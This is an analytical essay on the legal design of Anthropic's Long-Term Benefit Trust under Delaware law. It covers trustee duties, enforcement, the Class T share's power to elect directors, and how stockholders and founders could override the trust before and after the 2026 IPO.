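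The trust also cannot act until the trustees hold its property. In 2023 the LTBT held a small number of Class T shares with limited financial rights. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that it held a single share by October 2026. That share no longer carries any claim on profits, so it is valuable only for its power to elect directors. The trust agreement should therefore forbid the trustees to sell the share or trade its votes for favours, and the charter should bar the company from recognising a buyer.

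### Naming trustees and setting their duties

The agreement names the first trustees, explains how they make decisions and lists their powers. Morley and colleagues describe five voting trustees and one administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution. The administrative trustee has only narrow powers, meant to ensure that Delaware's courts and law govern the trust.

A trust agreement can set rules for how the trustees use their votes in the company, but it can't give them more votes than the charter does. It could, for example, require them to interview every candidate for the board or forbid them to elect anyone with a large stake in the company. It should also specify how many trustees must agree. If four out of five had to agree, two trustees could prevent the others from replacing a director.

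The agreement then has to set the standard for judging the trustees. By default, trustees must be loyal to the trust and take reasonable care. But under § 3303(a), which the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 412* (2020) reproduces, an agreement can expand, restrict or eliminate the ordinary rules for fiduciaries. A trust like the LTBT has to eliminate at least one of them, because trustees normally have to diversify a trust's investments, which makes no sense if the trust exists to hold one share.

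Suppose the trustees never ask for the report in which Anthropic's testers explain their unease about a new model, and then re-elect the directors who released it. Under a standard of reasonable care, that looks like a breach. If the agreement requires only good faith, which HB 412 defines as honesty plus "reasonable standards of fair dealing", trustees who honestly forgot to ask might well meet the standard. If the agreement makes them liable only for wilful misconduct, they are almost certainly safe.

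A strict standard, though, might discourage good candidates or make them timid, because trustees with no financial stake in the company have little to gain from a job that could get them sued over a judgment call. I would keep the duty of reasonable care but limit the damages trustees might have to pay. A court could still order them to do their job or remove them.

### Protecting the trustees and paying their costs

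Delaware law lets a trust agreement excuse trustees from much of their liability, but not from liability for their own wilful misconduct. Under the Delaware Code's *Reliance on governing instrument*, a trustee who relies in good faith on the agreement's written terms is also not liable "to a beneficiary" for a resulting breach. A purpose trust has no beneficiary, so it isn't obvious how far this protection extends when an enforcer sues. A careful drafter would write the protection into the agreement and state that it covers claims by enforcers.

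Trustees also need someone to pay for their legal defence. An ordinary trust can cover those costs from its own funds, but the LTBT's share pays no dividends and the trustees can't sell it, so a promise to reimburse them out of trust property would be nearly worthless. The money has to come from insurance or from Anthropic, which could end up paying the lawyers of trustees it is suing. To stop the company from withholding payment as leverage, the agreement should require it to pay the bills as they arrive and settle any dispute about them afterwards.

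The same problem affects routine work. Under a separate agreement with the company, the LTBT's trustees can request any resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse if the expense is clearly unreasonable and manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust. This test favours the trustees because it is hard for Anthropic to meet. But they still have to ask, whereas Meta pays money into the Oversight Board's trust years in advance.

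Under the Delaware Code's *Trustees entitled to compensation in accordance with instrument*, the trust agreement sets the trustees' pay, but the Court of Chancery can raise or lower it in limited circumstances, for instance if the trustees' duties have become substantially different from those expected at the start. Trustees who elected one director of a start-up in 2023 and now elect most of the board of a huge public company might have grounds for an adjustment.

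### Appointing someone to enforce the trust

The enforcer takes the place of the missing beneficiary, so a trust with a weak enforcer comes close to what Grant refused to allow, a trust that no one can enforce. For an AI company, the enforcer could plausibly be the company and its investors, a public official, or an independent organisation that cares about the purpose.

Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic chose to let the company itself enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Anthropic may have a right to sue anyway, because the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 89* allows the settlor, the person who creates a trust, to enforce it and to appoint others to do so.

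This choice protects investors from trustees who abuse their position, but it does much less for everyone else. A large investor will usually have more reason to object when the trustees are too cautious than when they are too lax. The company is also a doubtful enforcer once the trustees have elected most of its directors, because those directors would decide whether to sue the people who put them on the board.

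The statute's fallback, which is to ask a court to appoint an enforcer, is unlikely to help the public. The person asking needs more than a general public interest in the purpose, and almost everyone has only a general interest in the long-term benefit of humanity. Someone directly injured by a model might argue that her interest was special, but a court could easily disagree. The trust agreement can also remove the right to ask.

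An independent enforcer would fill this gap. The agreement could appoint a university's law school, for example, or a safety organisation that receives no money from the company, with its costs paid from a fund that the company can't cut off. The enforcer should not also be a trustee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0264* (2025), a bill on trusts for business purposes, would prohibit this, but Delaware's § 3556 does not.

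Since 2025, the choice of enforcer has also affected who can change a trust. The enforcers of a trust with no identifiable beneficiary can now take part in out-of-court settlements and modifications unless the trust agreement says otherwise (law firm Morris Nichols, *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update*, 2025). A drafter who wants an enforcer only to bring lawsuits needs to say so in the agreement.

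### Replacing trustees

Trustees die, resign and lose interest, and a purpose trust may outlast everyone who designed it. The trust agreement therefore needs rules on terms of office, vacancies, removal and deadlock.

The LTBT's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the 2023 accounts of the trust describe no company veto. With such short terms, the trustees regularly have to judge one another's work. Short terms also mean that a late or tied vote could leave the trust without trustees, so the agreement should let sitting trustees continue until their successors take over.

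The trust agreement needs its own rule on resignation. Under House Bill No. 103, if the agreement doesn't deal with resignation but has a procedure for appointing successors, a trustee or enforcer can resign on 30 days' written notice. All five voting trustees could leave in the same month after a dispute with the company. A court can appoint new trustees so that the trust continues, but this takes time, and the judge might choose people the drafters would not have wanted. Naming reserve trustees, or giving an outside organisation the power to appoint replacements, would avoid the problem. Delaware's 2026 changes to its rules on trust offices also cover people with power to appoint or remove fiduciaries, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026).

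### Which of the LTBT's terms are public

For three years, the LTBT was hard to judge because outsiders knew its agreement mainly through summaries by Anthropic and its lawyers. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked, partly because it had not published the terms on which stockholders could overrule them.

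The agreement was still private on 7 October 2026, when loops noted that the trust didn't have to make any public filings. On 22 October, in a Wall Street Journal article that ran in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Theo Francis wrote that the trust's provisions were undisclosed and that the trust could block important decisions. The 2023 accounts, however, mention only a right to advance notice of some of those decisions.

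Four days later, Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" among them, numbered 99.1 and 99.2. The trust agreement therefore appears to have been public since 26 October 2026. It is a better source for exact terms than the summaries, which are three years old and leave out many of the details that matter most in a dispute.

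| Part of the agreement | What the 2023 summaries disclosed | What they left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | It is the same as the company's | The full clause, and whether it follows changes to the company's charter |
| Trustees' decisions | There are five voting trustees | The majority they need for each kind of decision |
| Standard of conduct | They must use their powers to secure a responsible balance | Whether they owe reasonable care or something less |
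| Liability and pay | They have no financial interest in Anthropic | Their pay, and who covers their legal costs |
| Enforcement | The company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust | How much stock they need, for how long, and whether anyone else can sue |
| Succession | Trustees elect new ones after consulting the company | Grounds for removal, and what happens if all of them leave |
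| Changes to the trust | Large enough majorities of stockholders can change it without the trustees | The exact majorities |

### What a vague purpose costs

Publishing an agreement settles arguments about its wording, but that wording may still allow trustees to make opposite decisions. Suppose Anthropic's directors have released the model that worried its testers, and the trustees have to decide whether to re-elect them.

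One trustee thinks the directors served humanity well. She can point to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which describes Claude helping with the response to an Ebola outbreak and helping defenders find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. She argues that a long delay would have led to deaths and let less careful companies take the lead. Another trustee wants to replace the directors. He points out that attackers can use the same skill at finding flaws, and argues that "long-term" includes generations not yet born, so even a small chance of a permanent catastrophe outweighs a few months of benefits.

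Both are serious readings of the purpose, which doesn't specify how far ahead to look, how to compare a likely benefit with an unlikely disaster, or how much weight to give future people. A judge could check whether the trustees were honest, informed and free of conflicts. If they were, she would have little basis for preferring one reading over the other. Delaware's statute makes the trust valid despite Grant's worry about vague words, but it doesn't specify what those words require.

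The company has described the purpose in more detail but hasn't resolved the conflict. Its report measures progress under five "pillars", which include solving the technical problems of AI safety, expanding prosperity and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Releasing the model might help with prosperity and set back safety. The company also chose the pillars itself. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

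A vague purpose protects careless trustees, because almost any decision fits it. It can also weaken a conscientious trustee who objects to a release that the company and its largest investors are pressing for. She has no specific clause to rely on, so she has to defend her own view of humanity's interests.

The drafters had reasons to accept the drawbacks of a broad purpose clause. In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was rare to get such a structure right on the first try, though the drafters did not directly defend the clause's breadth. Anthropic expected trustees to focus mainly on extreme events, which are hard to list in advance. A fixed list of dangers written in 2023 could have missed the one that mattered, and the company could have obeyed the list while ignoring its point. A narrow purpose can also become impossible to carry out or irrelevant, which would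 put the trust's survival in doubt.

I think the drafters were right to keep the purpose broad, but the trustees can still have specific duties. In 2023 Anthropic gave the example of trustees making sure that its leaders had incentives to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks, rather than to put being first to market above everything else. An agreement could require them to put avoiding a catastrophe ahead of an earlier release. It could also require the trustees to obtain the safety test results before each board election and publish their reasons for re-electing anyone who had approved a disputed release. Specific duties help because a judge can find out whether the trustees asked for the test results, even though she can't determine whether a model will benefit humanity in the long term.

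## Giving the trust power to elect directors

The trust agreement governs how the trustees use their share, but the company's charter determines what the share can do. All the power of Anthropic's Class T share comes from a few charter clauses about board seats, and small differences in those clauses determine whether the trustees control the board or only influence it.

### Writing the share into the charter

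Under Delaware's corporation law, title 8 of the state's code, founders can take a few steps to create a share that gives a trust the power to elect directors. For example, the founders of a new AI company might want a trust to elect four of its seven directors.

1. They create a class of stock for the trust. Section 102(a)(4) requires the charter to set out each class and its powers, and section 151(a) allows a class to have full voting powers, limited ones or none. The founders should authorise only one share in the class. A board can normally issue any share that the charter authorises, and a second share in other hands could deadlock the class.
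2. They reserve four seats for that class under section 141(d). Owners of the other shares then have no vote on those seats, however many shares they buy.
3. They make sure that the trustees can remove the directors they elect. Section 141(k) gives the class this power by default, but with two gaps. It doesn't reserve to the class removals for cause, such as fraud. And if the board is staggered, so that only some directors face election each year, stockholders can't remove anyone without cause unless the charter allows it.
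4. They decide who fills a vacancy. Under section 223, the remaining directors elected by a class can fill that class's empty seats, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. The founders may prefer to leave the choice to the trustees.
5. They protect the trust's majority against a larger board. Section 141(b) leaves the number of directors to the bylaws unless the charter fixes it. If the board grew from seven to nine and ordinary stockholders filled both new seats, the trust's four directors would be in the minority.

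Section 228 lets stockholders with enough votes act by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. Trustees who hold the only share in a class can therefore replace a director in an afternoon once they agree on whom they want. If the company refused to recognise the new director, the trustees could ask the Court of Chancery under section 225 to decide who holds the seat.

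### Why a contract is weaker

Instead of giving the trust this power in its charter, the company could sign a contract promising to nominate the trust's candidates, but ordinary stockholders could still vote those candidates down. A contract also generally binds only those who sign it, while a charter binds all stockholders and directors, including those who arrive later.

The legality of contracts that restrict a board has also been uncertain. Shortly before the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, signed an agreement that required his approval for 18 kinds of decision. It also required the board to recommend his candidates to stockholders, fill certain vacancies with people he chose, and have no more than eleven members. A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued.

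In February 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery held in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* that the approval rights and those three promises about the board were invalid. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of the corporation unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and Moelis had relied on a contract. Laster noted that Moelis could have lawfully obtained much of the same power through the charter or a special class of preferred stock.

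Many other companies had signed similar agreements, and within months the legislature passed section 122(18). In force since August 2024, it lets a corporation agree with current or prospective stockholders to limit its own actions or to seek their consent first. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's judgment because the pension fund had sued too late, without deciding whether he had read section 141(a) correctly.

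Contracts are therefore more useful to an overseeing body than they were in 2023. A trust that holds a share could now sign an agreement giving it a veto over certain model releases. But such an agreement can't contradict the charter, include a term that would be illegal in a charter, or create a class of stock with its own board seats, and it doesn't release directors from their fiduciary duties. It makes sense to put the seats in the charter and use contracts for details such as access to information, roughly as Anthropic did.

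A private contract can also weaken a right in the charter, because section 218 allows stockholders to agree on how they will vote. loops inferred from the wording of Anthropic's September 2026 charter that the trust was a party to a "Voting Agreement", and raised the possibility that it bound the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The agreement wasn't public in early October, so this is a guess, and agreements of this kind usually end when a company goes public. Still, judging a trust's power to elect directors requires knowing what it has promised to do with its votes.

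### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic phased in the trust's power. As Morley and colleagues described the plan in 2023, the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, each step depended on time and fundraising, but the trust would be able to elect a majority within four years in any event. When the company closed its Series C funding round, it created both Class T and a board seat for Series C and later investors.

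A phase-in lets a company see how the trustees behave before they gain control. It also leaves the founders and investors in charge during the years when they could most easily change their minds, so it matters who decides that a milestone has been reached. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post based on a copy of the charter obtained from the State of Delaware, quotes a clause that depends on the date when the board "determines" that the company has raised $6 billion. This appears to be one of the milestones for the trust's seats. If so, the sitting directors decided when they would begin to lose their majority. The four-year limit would have let them delay the change but not prevent it, and with $13.7 billion raised by November 2024, they could hardly have denied reaching $6 billion.

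Even three seats out of five would not have given the trust's directors complete control. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required approval from either the investors' director or 61% of all directors for certain matters listed in a private agreement. Three of five directors is only 60%, so the trust's directors would have needed a fourth vote. The drafters probably chose 61% deliberately. The September 2026 charter dropped this rule, although loops thinks the investors' director probably kept some powers under the private agreement.

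By autumn 2026 the board had seven seats. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had four seats. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of them, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The company had not said which body appointed Liddell, so loops assigned him to the trust by elimination. The September amendment also merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, which did not change its power because it still held the whole class.

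### Three votes against three

Under section 141(b), a motion normally passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it. When all four of the trust's seats were filled, its directors could outvote the others four to three. When one of those seats was empty, the board could split three to three. The charter at the time gave the chief executive an extra vote to break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

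How much the tie-break matters depends on which side needs the board to act. If the trust's three directors had moved to delay a release that the officers were already preparing, the empty seat would have left them one vote short of a majority, and the motion would have failed on a tie even without Amodei's extra vote. If management had needed the board's approval, say for an enormous computing contract, the trust's directors could have blocked it with a tie, except that Amodei's extra vote would have approved it.

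Their one crude defence was to leave the room and deny the board a quorum. Unless the charter or bylaws set a lower quorum, a majority of all the seats must be present for a vote, which means four directors on a board of seven. With one seat vacant, three directors could prevent a vote this way. But this would also block every decision they wanted the board to make, and directors who did it repeatedly might face a claim that they had neglected their duties.

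These examples simplify by assuming that directors always side with whoever elected them. All directors owe their duties to the company, and Hastings might well agree with Amodei about a release. How many votes each side has still matters when directors are on good terms, because a director who knows she would lose a vote has less bargaining power before it.

The trustees could have solved the problem by electing one more director. They may have struggled to find a suitable person quickly, since loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. But the September charter amendment needed the board's approval, and the company adopted it while the trust had only half of the serving directors.

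### The seventh seat after the IPO

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that the company had set the price the day before and sold 980 million shares. Buyers in an American offering normally pay for and receive their shares within a day or two of the start of trading, so it is very likely that this offering has closed and the new share structure has taken effect.

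Private investors appear to have lost their reserved board seat in the change. All five classes in the prospectus are common stock, and only Class T elects its own directors. Stockholders with general votes elect the other three directors, and the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of those votes.

Exactly how the trust fills its fourth seat is less clear. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised board. "Generally" allows for an exception, presumably the rule, reported by Head Topics, that the trust only nominates the seventh director and needs the nominating committee's consent.

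In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi, another reader of the filing, also calls one of the Class T seats "trickier" than the others. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which covers the revised prospectus, still describes the trust as electing and removing a majority, so the revision doesn't seem to have changed the basic arrangement. The consent rule is probably real, but its details, including whether the committee can refuse candidates indefinitely, rest on one secondhand account, and only the new charter's text can settle them.

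The word "authorised" also matters because it includes empty seats. If the seventh seat is empty, the trust still has four of the seven authorised seats but only three of the six directors who can vote.

A refusal could therefore leave the board as it was in the autumn, with three directors from the trust and three from the general stockholders. The committee might turn down an AI safety researcher nominated by the trustees, and then a retired judge. Accounts of the IPO structure don't cover whether the chief executive still has his extra vote. If he does, management can get its proposals approved when the directors split evenly. If he doesn't, the trust's directors can block proposals that need approval, but they can't make the board delay a release or change its budget.

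| Directors able to vote | Trust's directors move to delay a release | Management asks for approval of a deal they oppose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four from the trust, three others | Passes, 4–3 | Fails, 3–4 |
| Three from the trust, three others, one empty seat | Fails, 3–3 | Fails, 3–3, unless the chief executive has an extra vote |
| Three from the trust, three others, and a seventh who sides with the trust's three | Passes, 4–3 | Fails, 3–4 |
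| Three from the trust, three others, and a seventh who sides with the others | Fails, 3–4 | Passes, 4–3 |

The committee can thus cut the trust's share of the board from a majority to half by rejecting a nominee. An empty seat hurts the trustees more than it hurts management, so the trustees have no equivalent leverage and would be under pressure to nominate someone the committee likes.

Two default rules of Delaware law reduce the effect of a nominating committee's refusal to accept a new director. Under section 141(b), a director whose term has ended stays in office until a successor takes over, so refusing a successor leaves the old director in place. The seat becomes empty only if that director dies, resigns or is removed, or if nobody has ever filled it. The board also chooses the members of its committees, unless the charter or bylaws restrict the choice. If the seventh director sided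 with the trust's three, they could vote to change the nominating committee before it refused anyone. With the seat empty, they would not have enough votes.

A seventh director chosen this way would need both sides' support to get the job, and neither side could dismiss her alone. That might make her a good judge of disputes between the trustees and the founders. But the trust does not control a board whose deciding vote belongs to a compromise candidate, and Anthropic's public description of a trust that elects the majority doesn't make this clear. A drafter who wanted the trust to control the board could let the committee object only on listed grounds, such as a conflict of interest, and seat the trustees' candidate automatically if the committee raised no valid objection within 30 days.

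### Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies

Nasdaq usually requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and to let independent directors choose board candidates and set executives' pay. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or other company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Anthropic is a controlled company. KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that it qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board, and that it relies on the exemption to have Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She doesn't count as independent because she is the company's president.

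The trust is meant to check management, but its power to elect directors allows a manager to sit on the committee that can reportedly refuse the trust's candidate. The trust isn't really the cause, though, because Anthropic would still qualify for the exemption if the trust didn't exist and the founders' share carried 50.1% of the votes for every seat.

The exemption is also optional. Anthropic could keep every manager off the nominating committee, and a charter could require this. That would be a simple and useful protection for any trust whose candidates need the committee's consent. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, which must consist of independent directors even at controlled companies. If Anthropic stopped qualifying for the exemption, Nasdaq would give it a year to appoint a majority of independent directors.

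KSL.com also reports that the board will become staggered once the Class F share is gone. This would slow outside stockholders who wanted to replace the directors they elect. The trustees might also have to wait up to three years for a Class T director's term to end, unless the charter expressly lets them remove those directors without cause.

### Using advance notice

Anthropic's charter also gave the trustees advance notice of what Morley and colleagues described in 2023 as key board actions that could materially affect the company's business or organisation. loops gives two examples from the charter in force before the IPO, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares, but doesn't include an ordinary public release among them.

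With enough warning, the trustees can change who votes on an action, though they can't forbid it. If the company tells them that it will hand a powerful model to a business partner in three weeks, they can ask for the safety tests and talk to the directors they elected. If one of those directors favours the transfer and can't explain why it is safe, they can replace her before the board votes. The new director has to read the papers and decide for herself, and she can't promise her vote in exchange for the seat. Three weeks is enough time for all of this, but three days would be too short to do much beyond making phone calls.

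A charter should therefore set a minimum notice period, list the documents the company must supply with the notice, and state what happens if the company gives no notice. A rule that the board can't validly approve the action until the period has passed would be stronger than a duty only to inform the trustees, because the trustees could ask a court to stop the transfer before it happens. A court order after the transfer would not help much, since a partner who has copied a model can keep using it even if the court cancels the deal.

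### Why the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive

The prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees don't approve individual product decisions, such as a change to Claude's content filters.

Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people, so Anthropic's founders could instead have let the trustees dismiss the chief executive or approve the annual plan. But anyone who exercises a board's powers this way also takes on the duties that go with them. The trustees would have had to follow the business almost as closely as directors do, and stockholders could have sued them over their decisions.

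Under the arrangement Anthropic chose, trustees who lost confidence in Amodei would first have to find directors who shared their view. The three directors they elect outright could dismiss him, four to three, if the seventh director voted with them.

With the seventh seat empty, the outcome of a vote to dismiss Amodei could depend on whether he stayed in the room. If he stayed, six directors would be present and a dismissal would need four votes. His conflict of interest would presumably bar him from casting a tie-breaking vote, but a tied motion would fail anyway. If he left, five directors would be present and three votes would be enough.

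If Amodei lost his job as chief executive, he would remain a director, and his successor would report to a board that included him. His seat is one of the three that general stockholders fill, so the trustees have no vote on it, and he would have a say in how the founders cast their 50.1%.

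## Deciding who can change or end the arrangement

Usually someone can rewrite the clauses that give the trustees their power, and the structure's designer has to decide who. If nobody can change the structure, its mistakes last as long as the company does. A clause that protects good trustees from interference also protects trustees who stop paying attention, or who feud until they can't agree on a director.

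If stockholders can change the structure easily, it may fail when people need it. Suppose the trustees replace two directors so that the board will hold back a model that worried its testers, and the share price falls by a fifth. Stockholders who had never thought about the trust now have a strong reason to get rid of it. The trustees can foresee this, so they may never replace the directors.

### Five ways to undo a trust's power

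The most obvious way to change the arrangement is to amend the charter. Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, only the board can propose an amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding votes must then approve it. An amendment that would change a class's powers or special rights for the worse also needs a separate majority of that class, even if its shares normally have no vote. A trust that holds the only share in its class can therefore veto an amendment that would cut its board seats from four to two.

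Delaware courts apply this class vote only to rights that belong specifically to the class, so an amendment can hurt a class without triggering the vote. In 2024 holders of non-voting shares in Fox and Snap claimed a separate vote on amendments that shielded officers from some lawsuits. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim because the right to sue officers was not specific to their class. Similarly, if an amendment added five board seats for other stockholders, the trust would still have its four, and the company could argue that the trust had no veto.

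Enlarging the board may not require a charter amendment. If the bylaws alone set the number of directors, stockholders can normally change it by majority vote under section 109, without the board's approval. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would be enough. A charter can protect the trust against this by giving it a majority of the seats, whatever the size of the board. Anthropic's charter probably does something similar, since the trust's seats are meant to be a majority of the authorised board.

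The risk from a merger is easier to overlook. The company could set up an empty subsidiary and merge with it on terms that cancel the trust's share. Section 251 requires the board and a majority of the outstanding votes to approve the merger, but it doesn't give each class of stock a separate vote. Delaware courts have held that a clause protecting a class against harmful amendments doesn't necessarily protect it against a merger with the same result. Lawyers for venture investors often write these clauses to cover mergers explicitly, and a trust needs the same wording.

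The charter can also provide for converting the special share into ordinary stock. One ordinary share among billions would give the trustees almost no voting power, so the clause has to state exactly what triggers a conversion and who must consent.

Finally, someone could change the trust agreement instead of the charter. An amendment could replace the five trustees, and the new trustees could then consent to converting the share. Requiring the trust's consent therefore does not protect against anyone who can choose the trustees. Anthropic might have a say in such an amendment because it is one of the LTBT's enforcers.

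### The override that Anthropic announced in 2023

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), it disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe against the trustees' actions and a safeguard for stockholders. Anthropic said it allowed such changes because the trust was experimental. The required supermajorities would rise as the trust gained seats, because the company would have more experience, less need to adjust the design and more at stake.

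That reasoning is sensible, but neither account gave any percentages. The critique that the trust might be powerless started from this omission. If the percentages were low, stockholders could abolish a trust they disliked, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough votes between them to do it. The threat alone could be enough to keep the trustees quiet. This worry is the hardest to dismiss, because outsiders can't easily tell whether trustees gave in or agreed with management all along.

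In 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave the charter's percentages for the required vote, which the charter called the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could reach the threshold in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

| Way of reaching the threshold | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
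| --- | --- | --- |
| Three groups each approve | More than half of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| All voting shares count together, except Class T | 75% | 85% |

Until November 2025, the first way didn't require a supermajority, which fits poorly with Anthropic's description. But changing the Class T provisions also took approval from at least 75% of the directors, which meant four of the five. From November 2024, the trust had the right to elect three of the five, and any two of those three could have blocked such a change to the charter.

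The post's writer later took a softer view and tentatively called the thresholds very reasonable, although public information did not show who held which voting shares. The writer had also worried that stockholders could subvert the trust by using their right to enforce it. Someone independent of the company replied that this right was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the trust's rules, but the writer had not verified that. It has since become public that neither Google nor Amazon held voting shares, so they could not have supplied the votes for an override.

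According to loops, by September 2026 the charter had no provision letting other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. The 2024 post's writer had noticed similar wording in the older charter but distrusted the obvious reading because it meant the share would exist forever unless the trust gave it up. Two people reached the same interpretation from different versions, which is some reason to believe it, though the 2024 writer admitted lacking the background to spot a well-hidden loophole.

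On this reading, the conversion clause prevents stockholders from taking the share away from the trustees, and it prevents the trustees from surrendering it on their own, for example under pressure from management. But the override that Anthropic announced in 2023 must then be somewhere else. loops presumes that the trust agreement allows a large majority of stockholders to dissolve the trust, and the 2024 post had also suggested that Anthropic's description might refer to that agreement. The charter's protection of the share would matter little if stockholders could replace or dissolve its holder through a different document.

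### The share classes after the IPO

The old thresholds counted Series A and other preferred stock separately. All five classes in the IPO structure are common stock, so Anthropic can't have kept those thresholds unchanged.

The business partners' Class N shares carry almost no voting power, but NDTV Profit reports that they generally become Class A shares when a partner transfers them to an unaffiliated buyer. Such a sale therefore creates new votes, which dilute only the other Class A holders. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC story, the founders' voting power can't be diluted and doesn't depend on how much of the company they own.

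That power comes from the Class F share, which the Founder LLC holds. The LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, and the majority decides. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member.

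Each founder also owns Class A shares and votes them separately. Financial Express puts these shares at about 1.6% of the company's total votes per founder after the offering. If all seven founders agree, they control about 61% of the general votes.

The new public investors have very little voting power by comparison. Dario Amodei's 237 million shares came to 3.2% of Class A after the offering, which implies a total of roughly 7.4 billion Class A shares. The 980 million shares sold in the IPO would then carry between 6% and 7% of the general votes. Even if every buyer voted against a change that needed 85% approval, they would fall well short of the roughly 15% needed to block it.

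Employees' Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters. Neither Financial Express nor NDTV Profit lists those matters, so it is less clear what employees can decide with these shares.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

One commentator reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the LTBT. That is right only if a special provision lets them act without the trust's consent, most likely by changing or ending the trust itself. They can't vote out the directors the trust elects, because only the holder of the Class T share elects and removes them. They can't rely on an ordinary charter amendment either, because the board has to propose one and the trust normally elects at least half of the directors.

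Class E makes such a provision plausible. The company would have little reason to issue employees a separate class of stock with no financial value unless it wanted their approval for a few exceptional decisions, and changing the trust is an obvious candidate. The same commentator reports that employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If so, most of the votes would go to employees who have given up some of their personal gain. But they would still work for the founders, and their chosen charities would receive more if the share price rose.

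How hard an override is depends on the percentage required and on which votes count. Suppose that a change needed 75% or 85% of all general votes, the two figures from the old charter, and that the Class F share counted in full.

| Approval needed | Share of the other votes needed, if the founders start with Class F's 50.1% | Share of the other votes needed, if they also vote their own shares and start with 61% |
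| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | About 50% | About 35% |
| 85% | About 70% | About 61% |

The founders have 50.1% of the votes, so to reach 75% they need another 24.9 percentage points, about half of the remaining 49.9. To reach 85% they need 34.9 points, or about 70% of the remainder. If the rule counts all outstanding votes, as the old one did, not voting has the same effect as voting no. Many small investors never vote, which makes that 70% harder to get, but they have few of the votes here. Employees and early investors hold most of the votes the founders don't have, and the founders know many of them.

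The table illustrates the effect of Class F and doesn't state the current rule. The last published rule, in the old charter, required either 85% of the votes or approval from three groups, two of which held preferred stock that no longer exists. Financial Express, NDTV Profit and The Standard describe the new structure but don't give the percentage needed to change the trust. Anyone who wants to rely on the trust needs to find that percentage in the charter and trust agreement that Anthropic filed with its prospectus, and check whether Class F counts towards it. If the rule required 85% but excluded Class F, the founders would have little more influence than their own shares give them. Requiring a separate Class E vote would also change the result, because the founders hold no Class E shares and would have to persuade their employees.

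Class F also protects the trust from other stockholders. As long as the share counts, they have only 49.9% of the votes, so they can't reach any supermajority without the founders. Before the IPO, a large enough group of investors could in principle have done so. This protection makes the trustees more dependent on the goodwill of the seven founders, two of whom are the company's chief executive and its president.

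### After the founders leave

The Class F share ends once most of the co-founders are no longer involved, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The report doesn't give the exact trigger, which matters because the share keeps its 50.1% of the vote as founders leave. If three left and the share survived, the remaining four would each have a vote and any three of them could decide. A drafter could avoid this concentration by reducing the share's voting power each time a founder leaves.

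Once Class F has gone, Class A holders elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board also divides into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so with seven seats, two or three directors would come up for election each year. Companies used to favour staggered boards like this because they slow hostile takeovers. Most large American companies now elect all their directors annually, which makes them quicker to respond to stockholders on matters such as pay and strategy.

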